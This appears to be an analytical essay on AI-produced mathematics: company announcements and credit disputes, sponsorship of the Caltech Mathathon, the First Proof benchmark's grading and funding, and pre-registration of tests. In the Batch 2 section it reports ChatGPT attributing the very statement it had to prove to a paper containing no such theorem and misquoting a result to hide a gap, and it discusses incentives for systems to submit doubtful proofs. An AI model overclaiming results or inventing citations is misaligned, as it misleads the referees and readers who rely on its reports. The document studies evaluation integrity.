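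In an interview in The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026), Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said that a human author of one of the proofs would have won "an instant Fields Medal", the highest prize in mathematics. The release included a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". Some of the papers later needed correction or withdrawal, according to a summary accompanying the article.

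Publishing all 722 papers on one day suits a company seeking headlines better than it suits the papers' readers. If a specialist needed 20 hours to study each paper properly, reading them all would take 14,440 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Lean can do much of the checking, but someone still has to trace the earlier literature and explain why a result matters. Releasing 15 papers a week would have spread this work over about 48 weeks and reduced the news coverage, without affecting whether the theorems were true.

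The question of credit came up again in November, when a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credited the employee, "with the help of" the company's AI tool. OpenAI had credited agents for the Navier–Stokes proof, and it argued in August that claiming human authorship of a proof made entirely by a machine would misrepresent both machine and human work. That is a good reason to name the model, but the company also has a strong incentive to play down what people contributed, because the most valuable claim it can make about an agent is that it worked alone.

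### The mathematicians' declarations

Mathematicians had already raised concerns in the Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics, and OpenAI wrote in August that it had "deep respect and understanding" for the signatories. Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) announced a second statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which he and 24 other Fields medallists had written. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September.

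The medallists argue that solving problems is a means to an end. A mathematician who works on a hard problem gains insight even when the attempt fails, teaches others what they have learned and finds new questions. Companies want solved problems because these demonstrate what their models can do. The medallists warn that if companies produce proofs faster than people can absorb them, they may destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. The declaration also objects to rushed announcements and poor attribution.

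Terence Tao's signature was notable because he had been optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months before. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that he now described companies as "increasingly focused on the race" to build powerful autonomous systems, whatever their value to society. The video had already used his reputation to promote OpenAI, and he couldn't undo that when he changed his mind.

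Some mathematicians went further. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) asks members to pledge publicly not to work for AI companies and not to publish text that a model wrote. A third pledge, to avoid AI in core mathematical work, is optional.

Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but didn't sign the medallists' declaration. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum between mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand and those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He puts himself among those who care most about the problems, and thought the declaration implied that their attitude was wrong. He also feared that the field would split into hostile camps. But he supported one of the medallists' main points with an example from his childhood. At about 11 he tried to prove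 Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but came away with a better grasp of how sequences of powers behave.

Gowers disclosed that he has contacts in OpenAI's mathematics group, early access to some of its models and free use of its most expensive ones, but has never taken money from the company. Free access is a modest secondary interest. But his research also gives him a reason to resent these systems. His group had been trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and language models have removed one of the main motives for that work.

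Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, rejects the medallists' case more directly. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He expects mathematicians to learn to interpret machine-made proofs, just as they got used to computer-assisted ones. He adds that finding longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and that nobody regrets that satellites now do it.

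The comparison with longitude works for people who need the answer, such as an engineer who relies on a theorem and may not care how anyone found it. It works less well for people who wanted to understand, since sailors didn't want to know their longitude for the pleasure of working it out. Nguyen's argument also doesn't address the complaints about rushed announcements or about attribution, as someone who welcomes all of OpenAI's proofs can still think the company should have cited Miller.

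M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, criticises the declaration on different grounds. He finds it naive to complain that corporations have commercial aims, and says universities have long rewarded mathematicians for producing papers. He argues that it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for being good at it. He is right that companies didn't invent this measure of success, but their publicity makes it more influential, because a list of solved problems makes a better headline than better understanding does.

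### The Caltech Mathathon

The sharpest argument about sponsorship concerned a student contest. Organisers at the California Institute of Technology, many of them undergraduates, planned a weekend in which 100 teams would use AI models to try to solve open research problems. On the event's website, Caltech Mathathon, they described it as the first hackathon devoted to research-level mathematics. Each team would get 40 hours and $20,000 in compute credits, and Anthropic and OpenAI together promised the full $2 million in credits.

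An early version of the website also listed DARPA's US defence research programme expMath and several technology firms and investors, including the AI company Cognition. It gave the dates as 9 to 11 October, but the organisers later changed them to 30 October.

Besides producing finished proofs, teams had to defend their results before leading mathematicians, who would judge how well the teams understood them. The organisers planned a first round of prizes at the event for the most promising and best-explained work, and a second after mathematicians had had time to verify the results. The delay was a sensible safeguard, because a judge can't reliably check a new research proof in an afternoon.

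The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026) called on the organisers to abandon the event. Its first four signatories were doctoral students at Caltech, and others included Fournier-Facio and the Fields medallist Peter Scholze. It had 771 signatories when the blog Proofs and Prompts published it on 10 September.

The signatories start from the premise that AI companies "see research mathematics as an advertising opportunity". In their view, the companies would take credit for talented students' work and care only whether Claude or ChatGPT had proved the flashiest result. The record of that summer supports the claim about advertising. The event's website also opened with a list of recent AI breakthroughs and asked what mathematicians were for "when AI can solve conjectures faster", which reads much like a sponsor's pitch. But the rules rewarded explanation, and a company that wanted only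 flashy theorems could have produced them itself, as OpenAI did in October.

The signatories called the suggestion that AI could solve conjectures faster than people "empirically dubious". That part of the letter aged badly within weeks.

Their second premise is that the contest would leave others to verify the proofs. Students would produce proofs in a hurry, perhaps without the expertise to check them, and the rules didn't require them to post their results publicly afterwards. Professional mathematicians would then spend weeks finding the errors, without pay or credit. The organisers' second round of prizes partly answers this objection, since it gave teams a reason to get their proofs right. But the objection still partly holds, because the plan depended on the mathematical community to verify the proofs, and the prizes were for the teams.

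As a rough estimate, if each of the 100 teams produced one claim that took 20 hours to check, checking them all would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work. Paying checkers $100 an hour would cost $200,000, a tenth of the credits' list value. To meet this objection, a sponsor could have offered that money and required teams to submit proofs in Lean where possible.

The third premise concerns unequal access. The signatories argue that there is no realistic future in which every research mathematician receives $20,000 in credits to prove a result. According to OpenAI's announcements, the ten August solutions cost an average of about $200 each, excluding failed attempts, while the Navier–Stokes proof cost millions. Many departments could afford $200. Researchers who work on ordinary problems may therefore need much less than a Mathathon team received, but those who work on the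 most famous problems may never be able to compete. The contest gave 100 teams access that few of them would otherwise have had, although only for a weekend.

The fourth premise, harm to young researchers, contains two claims. The first is that someone who has spent years on a problem may have to drop it when a team publishes a quick solution, and the field may lose whatever a slower approach would have revealed. This is plausible, and it applies equally to an AI company's own announcements. The second is that students who took part might damage their reputations by associating with Anthropic and OpenAI. That harm would come from other mathematicians, including members of hiring committees. Some of the signatories could help prevent it by not holding participation in a weekend contest against anyone.

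The organisers replied in a statement, *A response from Mathathon*. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI退出数学活动赞助，此前被批抢功制造"垃圾数学"* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Business Insider, they hadn't meant to cause such a stir. They said events like theirs help young people stay enthusiastic about mathematics and hopeful at a confusing time, that they had never run anything so large, and that they were grateful for the feedback. This is a fair account of why students might want such an event, but it doesn't address who would check the results, which was the more practical of the letter's complaints.

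OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship on 10 September. Dan Roberts, a research lead at the company, acknowledged that AI's progress in mathematics "is disruptive" and said OpenAI wanted to engage more with mathematicians on how to use the technology and communicate its effects. The company has also set up an Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. The group could warn OpenAI about a missing citation or a badly timed announcement, but OpenAI's staff will still make the decisions unless the group can delay a release.

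McKay (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Beefing With Mathematicians, Will No Longer Sponsor Caltech 'Mathathon'* that Anthropic remained on the website as a top sponsor and that neither company answered Business Insider's questions. OpenAI's departure satisfied some critics but may have made the contest more useful to Anthropic. A striking proof could have come from either company's model while both were sponsors, so Anthropic could expect a larger share of the attention once OpenAI left.

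The event later became the Caltech x SAIR Mathathon, and its web page moved to the competition site of the SAIR Foundation, a nonprofit that Tao helped to found (Learning Curve's *How a Student-Led AI Math Contest Became a Lightning Rod* links to the page). A nonprofit partner can make the organisers somewhat more independent of a sponsor, especially if it holds the money and appoints the judges. The fairest test of the open letter's main prediction would be to count how many of the teams' claims survived until the second round of prizes, and how many hours other people spent checking them.

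### A similar complaint in biology

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that around 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found an enzyme system similar to CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that a team there had already found essentially the same system and discussed it with Claude before publishing. He didn't accuse Anthropic of copying on purpose, and thought people had probably steered the search more than the company implied.

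Anthropic said that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them. This denial is firmer than the one OpenAI gave Buckmaster, though outsiders can't easily check either. Two groups searching the same databases can also find the same thing independently. Mestre's suspicion about human guidance may matter more to readers, because the announcement's value to Anthropic lay in the claim that its agents had made the discovery.

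### Which harms come from sponsorship?

One way to separate the causes is to imagine a public institute with nothing to sell that had the same models and produced the same proofs. It would have had less reason to start a multimillion-dollar effort because of a rumour about Anthropic, or to release 722 papers in one day. It would probably have been more willing to publish its failures from the start. Universities exaggerate in press releases too, so the institute would still have had some of the same faults.

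Other harms would have remained even if the public had owned the AI systems. Machines would still have solved doctoral students' thesis problems, mathematicians would still have had more proofs than they could read, and departments would still have needed a new way to judge young researchers. These problems come from the speed of AI progress, so ending company sponsorship of student contests would do almost nothing about them, and it would take away one of the few ways for students to try the strongest models.

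The complaints by Buckmaster and Mestre, by contrast, arise because AI companies sell research tools to scientists and also compete with them for discoveries, so scientists have to trust a competitor with their unpublished work. More considerate announcements wouldn't fix that. A nonprofit that Tao founded now offers mathematicians open models and computing through the Open Math OS platform, according to UCLA's *Mathematicians develop their own AI tools amid concerns over commercial models* (2026). If the open models are good enough for the work, mathematicians could use them instead of sharing ideas with a rival.

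Seeking publicity also makes some of the harms of rushing worse. The Navier–Stokes problem had been open for generations, and a few weeks' delay would have given OpenAI time to consult Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Buckmaster about credit, with little harm to science. But OpenAI believed that a rival was close, and a company that waits alone may lose publicity to its rivals, as Google DeepMind did at the Olympiad. The companies would need to agree on a waiting period, or journals and prize committees would have to refuse credit to those that ignored it.

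## Independent judging: who runs the test and who scores it

In most of the mathematics disputes, the AI company picked the problems, ran its own system, decided whether an answer was good enough and announced the result. An organiser can take over some of these roles and leave the company the rest. A company that controls the questions, the scoring and the publication can pick tasks that suit its system, mark generously and hide bad results. If it also runs the system, it can retry failures, give hints or use more computing than any customer would pay for. At the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, outsiders wrote the questions and official markers scored Google DeepMind's answers, but the company still ran its own model.

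First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, shows what changes as outsiders take over more of these powers. It tested AI systems on three batches of ten research problems in February, June and October 2026. Mathematicians had solved each problem in their own work but not yet published the proof, so no system could have learned it from the internet.

### Batch 1: the companies run their own systems

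In February, the organisers posted ten problems, gave anyone interested a week to work on them and then released the human proofs. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers had no funding and planned no formal grading, only a message board where mathematicians could discuss the answers. They therefore controlled only the questions.

OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and posted its attempts on 14 February. At first it thought its proof of Problem 2 was probably right. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI said it had concluded from the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis that this proof was wrong. It still believed that at least five others had a high chance of being correct. Outsiders could find the mistake because OpenAI had posted every attempt, including the poor ones.

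OpenAI was also frank about its method. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed work between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. The model was still in training. James R. Lee, an OpenAI researcher, said it could solve two of the problems at the start and, by the company's own estimate, solved at least three more as training went on.

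The figure "at least five out of ten" therefore doesn't measure how often any one version of the model succeeds on its own. OpenAI admitted the help, much as a student would normally thank a supervisor in print for saying which approach to retry. It also acknowledged that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation. It added an appendix of prompts meant to resemble the exchanges, though a log of the real exchanges would have been more useful.

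Moskowitz reports that the organisers found some submissions nearly impossible to check and often couldn't tell how much of the work a model had done without help.

### Batch 2: the organisers run the systems and referees score them

For the second batch, the organisers set up a non-profit foundation and took over the running, scoring and publishing. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians offered problems they could solve in at most eight pages, and that another expert checked each proof. The contributors promised not to take a job or consulting work with an AI company between March and September 2026, so that no company could hire them during the test. They also wrote down beforehand how new and how difficult they thought the solution was, which is a limited form of pre-registration.

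Four systems took part. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt for each problem. University teams entered three harnesses: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. ProofCouncil and the Moonshot Harness relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and Momus relied mainly on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

First Proof ran the harnesses on cloud servers it controlled. Each system had 24 hours for the ten problems and no human help. Entrants had to let First Proof publish the output, logs and code, so bad results would become public too. But the underlying models still ran on their makers' servers, and First Proof had to trust that OpenAI was supplying the same model everyone else used. To cheat, someone at OpenAI would have had to spot the ten questions among ordinary customers' requests and step in. Abouzaid and colleagues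 call the systems' autonomy "near-guaranteed", which seems fair.

About 30 referees, suggested by the people who wrote the problems, met at Harvard for two days in June to grade the answers. Each answer carried a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and was reviewed by at least two experts in the field. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. An answer that needed only minor revisions counted as a pass. A gap was minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone checking the repair.

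| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Stochastic equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
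| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| **Passed** | **6** | **5** | **5** | **1** |
| Computing cost | $3,186 | $4,799 | $117 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 answers, 17 passed and 19 were rejected. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer, but no single system passed on that many. ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 5 used a different approach from the human proof and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

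Only a specialist would have caught some of the failures. On Problem 4, ChatGPT essentially cited the statement it had to prove, attributing it as a theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem. On Problem 5, it misquoted a known result, which hid the main difficulty. OpenAI had supplied the prompt, which included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". That instruction may have encouraged the model to claim too much. Some of the university harnesses flagged their answers to the same two problems as incomplete.

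Citations were poor throughout. Several answers to Problem 2 borrowed terminology and even labels from a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem, without crediting it for the argument. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's answer immediately for this. It passed in First Proof because the organisers had told referees to give any comprehensible, correct proof at least "minor revisions", however bad its citations. That rule is reasonable for measuring whether AI can prove things, but fewer answers would have passed a test of whether AI can write publishable papers.

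Small decisions about how to run the systems also affected the margins. Errors on OpenAI's servers left ProofCouncil without an answer to Problem 6, while ChatGPT's answer there came from a separate retry. The organisers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have earned a flawless verdict, since it had done at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem. That verdict would have made its lead 7 to 5 instead of 6 to 5.

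In *ProofCouncil* (2026), the harness's developers leave Problem 6 out of their analysis because of a server error, and compare their six passes out of nine with ChatGPT's four. They disclosed this and had a good reason, since a server error is not evidence of the harness's quality. But ChatGPT had solved Problem 6, so excluding it also doubles their lead from one problem to two.

A press article, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), ranks the UCLA harness second and OpenAI's entry third, although the editors judged that both passed the same five problems. The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as OpenAI's entry.

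### What blind grading removes

Blind grading stops a referee from favouring or punishing a particular company. In June, the referees did not know which answer was OpenAI's. This mattered because a pass could depend on how confident a referee was that someone else could fix a gap.

The editors, however, could see which system had produced each answer, and they turned the referees' reports into the final verdicts. For Problem 8, the referees debated whether ProofCouncil's answer deserved a rejection or major revisions, and the editors recorded a rejection. The choice between those two verdicts did not affect the number of passes, and First Proof published the reports and the editors' reasoning, so readers can check for favouritism. It would still be easy to hide the systems' names from the editors until they had settled the verdicts.

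The animal names also couldn't hide that every answer came from a machine. A referee who disliked AI could mark all four systems harshly, and one who found it exciting could be generous to all of them. Either bias might change the number of passes without changing the ranking. Mixing in a few human proofs would have been one way to test for this.

Referees can also have a personal stake in an answer. One referee for Problem 2 complained that it was "pretty shocking" that an answer cited other papers but not "mine". The complaint was justified, and the answer still passed.

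### What it leaves untouched

Blind grading can't correct a skewed set of questions. No human sat the test behind Castelvecchi's headline that humans outperformed AI. The organisers chose only problems that a mathematician had already solved, so humans were bound to have a perfect record. Choosing only problems that AI had solved and people hadn't would give the opposite result.

The organisers also tried the problems on several public models in April, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none solved any of the ten in the final set. They didn't try ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because they couldn't use it without letting OpenAI retain the data. Momus therefore relied on a model that had already failed these problems, while the other three systems relied mainly on one that had not been tested on them. This is the same kind of bias as in Humanity's Last Exam, but it was probably small here. The organisers dropped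 only two problems at this stage, and the Princeton team reported technical faults that corrupted parts of its run.

Contributors can have ties to entrants too. Two mathematicians at ETH Zurich set Problem 3, and the only system to pass it was ProofCouncil, which was built largely at ETH Zurich. The published record makes a leak very unlikely, because the contributors' main idea was to connect the problem to a well-known conjecture about sums of numbers, and ProofCouncil's answer did not make that connection. If the full answers had not been published, readers would have had to rely on the organisers' word.

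Even a neutral organiser would struggle to choose a balanced set of problems, because how long a problem takes people is evidently a poor guide to how hard AI will find it. The contributors of Problem 7 found their answer in about an afternoon, and all four systems passed. Those who set Problem 6 had worked on it for four or five months, yet two systems produced essentially flawless proofs. Larry Guth of MIT estimated that Problem 4 had taken him about two weeks of part-time work, and no system made substantial progress on it.

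Ten problems are also very few. If they were a random sample of similar problems, a score of six out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate between about 31% and 83%. Luck could easily explain the difference between six passes and five.

### Batch 3: a penalty for wrong answers

First Proof tested five systems between 2 and 5 October on problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. Thirty experts then graded the anonymised answers at Carnegie Mellon University. This time they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Previously, a correct proof with bad citations had to be given the same grade as a correct proof with a small mathematical gap.

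In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report how many problems each system answered with an average correctness score of at least 0.5, a threshold that allows small, easily corrected errors. Nine of the researchers had worked on UCLA's harness for the second batch, a conflict of interest that they disclose, but UCLA had no entry in the third. The models come from First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026).

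| System | Main models | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

For the first time, a wrong answer could lose points, while a blank or an honest partial answer scored zero. A simplified version shows why this should change a system's behaviour. Suppose a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses w points. A system whose proof has a probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)w points if it submits, so submitting pays only when

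p > w / (1 + w)

If there is no penalty for a wrong proof, a system should submit every proof it has, however doubtful. If the penalty equals the reward for a correct proof, it should submit only proofs that are more likely right than wrong. The penalty also saves referees time, because a bad proof can take longer to read than a good one.

First Proof's chart of the scores shows that Siege left some of the problems unanswered. A mathematician who has to check every answer might prefer a system that passes three problems and leaves the rest blank over one that passes four and submits six bad proofs. But a blank and a wrong proof count the same in the headline scores of nine, seven, four, three and zero, so comparing systems by those scores restores the incentive to guess.

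First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil spent $1,888, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which received one query per problem, spent $36. ProofCouncil passed two more problems than GPT-6 Astra, at an extra cost of about $926 each. Adding a harness, the extra software around a model, doesn't guarantee a better score. MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra but passed three fewer problems than the model did on its own. Jiang and colleagues warn that the comparison can't isolate what a harness adds, because the systems differed in their models and tools as well as their design.

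Citations had improved but were still weak. The referees found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. The writing was worse, with about a third of ProofCouncil's answers receiving a negative average score for exposition, although four others earned full marks.

First Proof's announcement draws some conclusions that the data can't fully support. It says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. OpenAI's model did improve by two, from five to seven, but ProofCouncil's official score rose by three, from six to nine. Its increase was two only if it is credited with Problem 6 from June. The two batches also contained different problems, and Jiang and colleagues advise against pooling them. The scores probably rose because the models were better, given what they achieved elsewhere that autumn, but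 an easier set of problems could have helped.

The announcement also says that open-weight models lag much further behind closed ones in research mathematics than on general benchmarks. Humanize made major errors in every answer it submitted, at a cost of about $2,000. But it was the only open-weight entry, so its result reflects one team's harness as well as the model. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027, which should give better evidence of the gap.

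### Who was allowed in, and who came

First Proof admitted only systems whose models the public could already use. This rule excluded Google's Aletheia, a system designed for mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos from the second batch. Moskowitz reports that the organisers turned down offers to test companies' internal models. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, said that a public service for mathematicians had to test models they could use. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician, told Castelvecchi that he would have liked the internal models to be tested too, to learn what the most advanced systems could do.

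It is worth knowing both what mathematicians can buy and what AI companies can do, but no single score can show both. The June results were a fair guide to the first but a poor guide to the second, since OpenAI announced only two months later that an internal model had settled or advanced ten open problems. The rule did prevent a repeat of February, when readers had to take OpenAI's word for how an unreleased model had worked. First Proof could also test internal models separately, with the organisers controlling the prompts and publishing everything, and label those results as a preview. That would give a company publicity for a model nobody else could try, which is a good reason to keep such results out of the main ranking.

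OpenAI was the only large AI company to enter the second batch. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that only OpenAI and the three university teams agreed to the stricter rules. The final table therefore can't show how Google or Anthropic would have done with their own entries. Companies that expect a poor result have an obvious reason to stay away, but those that stayed away may also have been busy or have objected to publishing their code. A company's absence is harder to interpret than a bad score, and careful grading can't change that.

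Anthropic entered the third batch with Siege, a harness built on Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.1 was also available, since ProofCouncil used it, so Anthropic might have done better than Siege's three passes. OpenAI, by contrast, entered GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting. To compare the companies, an organiser could run each one's strongest public model with the same prompt, whether or not the company had asked to take part.

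### Money from the companies being tested

First Proof asked for donations from the companies whose systems it was considering testing, and Anthropic and OpenAI both gave. Abouzaid and colleagues call these donations unrestricted and say the money went towards creating the problems and assessing the answers, including modest research funding for each referee. None of it paid the editors or the foundation's directors. First Proof raised separate money from foundations to test the universities' systems, and it publishes full reports of its spending.

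OpenAI therefore helped to pay the people who graded its answers, but it didn't choose the referees and couldn't overrule them. The referees also didn't know which answers came from a donor, so a referee who hoped to please OpenAI could have done so only by grading all the systems generously, including those of its competitors.

The donations don't seem to have secured donors a place in the test or protected them from bad results. Anthropic gave money for the second batch but didn't enter it. It entered the third, and its system passed fewer than half as many problems as OpenAI's. Other funders of the third batch included the US defence research agency DARPA, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Google's charitable arm.

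Some risk remains because the editors know who the donors are when they decide which systems to admit and what to put in a headline. Donors can't direct how the organisers spend an unrestricted gift, but they can decide not to give again. The funding section of the June paper doesn't list how much each company gave, so readers can't judge how much First Proof depends on each donor. Adding the amounts would be an easy improvement.

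### The shortage of referees

Expert time was the scarcest resource. Thirty people working eight hours a day for two days provide 480 hours, or about 12 hours for each of the 39 answers in the second batch. Mohammed Abouzaid, the Stanford mathematician who conceived the project with Rachel Ward, said that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Williams called grading them "a painful, thankless task".

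Paying referees and limiting the length of answers both help. First Proof capped answers at 12 pages in its second batch. Software such as Lean could do some of the checking for referees, but Jiang and colleagues point out that it checks only the exact statement it is given. People still have to confirm that this statement matches the intended problem.

The shortage also affects independence, because in a narrow field the few people able to judge a proof may include the problem's author, the author's collaborators and mathematicians who consult for AI companies. First Proof banned its contributors from such work. Extending the ban to referees would remove a possible conflict of interest, but it would also shrink an already small pool.

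### Borrowing a jury from a human contest

An organiser can use the judges of an existing competition instead of recruiting new ones. In the International Linguistics Olympiad, school pupils work out the rules of unfamiliar languages from a few examples. The AI company Cohere hosted the IOL-AI Challenge, and the olympiad's own jury graded the answers. Cohere had a conflict of interest as host because it sells its own models. Leaving the scoring to the jury dealt with the most obvious danger, that the host would influence the scores. But a host can still influence who enters, how the systems run and how the results reach the public. To check these, a reader would want published rules and logs like those First Proof required.

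The 2026 International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, another contest for school pupils, had an AI Model Track. Such a track can use tasks that the organisers need for the pupils anyway, which makes it hard for a sponsor to arrange questions that suit its own system. But questions written for teenagers soon stop being useful as a test of AI. Two companies' models had already reached gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. First Proof's research problems were supposed to stay useful for longer, but in October at least one system solved each of the ten.

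## Pre-registration and open results

If a company runs ten tests and shows independent judges only one, even perfectly fair marking won't reveal the other nine. Pre-registration addresses this problem with a dated public record, made before a test, of what the organiser will test, how it will score the answers and what it will publish.

Registration makes a test public, so a company that doesn't publish the results can't pretend it never ran the test. It also fixes the main measure before anyone knows which measure will look best. Suppose a model is no better than its rival, and a company compares the two on 12 measures. If each measure has a 5% chance of showing a convincing lead by luck, and the measures are independent, the chance that at least one shows such a lead is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. If the company has to name its main measure in advance, the chance that this measure shows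 such a lead by luck is only 5%. The company can still report the other 11, but readers will know that it picked them afterwards.

Registration doesn't make a test fair. A company can register a lopsided comparison and then carry it out exactly as planned.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large heart-research trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

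Kaplan and Irvin say their design can't show whether registration caused the change in results. Every later trial was registered, so nobody can separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in running trials. Eighteen of the 25 later trials first received funding in the 1990s, so some may have been registered when they were already under way. Tougher comparisons are a less likely explanation, because about 60% of the trials in both periods compared the treatment with a placebo.

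The later trials offer better evidence. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to make that measure the main one after seeing the results, between 12 and 14 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, close to the earlier 57%. Switching measures could therefore account for most of the fall, though this doesn't prove that the earlier researchers did it.

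*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis held up in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but researchers choose which format to use, and they may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they doubt.

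Registered reports combine a fixed plan with a journal's promise to publish, and the promise may matter more. Psychology studies that had only a registered plan have been compared with unregistered ones, with mixed results. One comparison matched 193 studies of each kind and did not find fewer positive results among the registered ones. For an AI company, the equivalent of the journal's promise is a publication date that it can't move after seeing the score.

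Plans also do little good if nobody compares them with the final report. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five had endorsed rules against undeclared changes, yet 58 of the 67 trials (87%) broke them. The trials correctly reported 76% of their planned main measures and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 undeclared measures each. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

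COMPare shows that researchers often depart from their plans without saying so, which the team could detect only because the plans were on record. It had no unregistered trials for comparison, so it can't show whether registration reduces bias. None of these studies assigned registration at random, so the argument that registration reduces bias depends mainly on the arithmetic of choosing among measures and on the 12 heart trials.

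Pre-registration is also easier to get around in AI testing than in drug trials. A company can run a benchmark in an afternoon, look at the score and only then register the test, but it can't secretly run a five-year drug trial first. Registering an AI test therefore protects readers only if the company couldn't have run it beforehand, because the organiser had kept the questions secret or because the model didn't exist yet.

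### A model registration

Suppose a company wants to show how well its model finds mistakes in contracts. An outside organiser has planted one serious error in each of 100 contracts and kept them secret. The registration might read as follows.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Model version | The version dated 3 March, run on the company's own public service |
| Harness | The company's contract-review software, with a copy of the code held by the registry |
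| Prompts | One prompt for all contracts, attached in full |
| Attempts | One per contract; a crash, refusal or blank answer counts as a failure |
| Computing budget | At most $5 per contract at list price |
| Human help | None after the run starts |
| Scoring rule | The main measure is the share of contracts in which the answer identifies the planted error and raises no more than two false alarms. Two lawyers chosen by the organiser score each answer without knowing who wrote it, and a third settles disagreements |
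| Comparison group | 20 commercial lawyers with at least five years' experience, each reviewing five contracts for an hour apiece, with reference books and internet search but no AI |
| Stopping rule | The test ends after one run through all 100 contracts, and nobody adds or drops any |
| Publication | All scores, logs and costs on 1 June, whatever the result and whether or not the company releases the model |

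The first row lists the service as well as the model because the same model can score differently depending on who runs it. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) tested one open model on 128 business tasks through two cloud providers. It scored 26 on the first and 62 on the second. A later check found that the first provider rejected requests with more than four images, although the test called for up to 13, and that the second cut off long answers. Leaving failed responses out of the calculation also changed the ranking in the paper's comparison of eleven systems. A registration should therefore specify how blank answers are scored.

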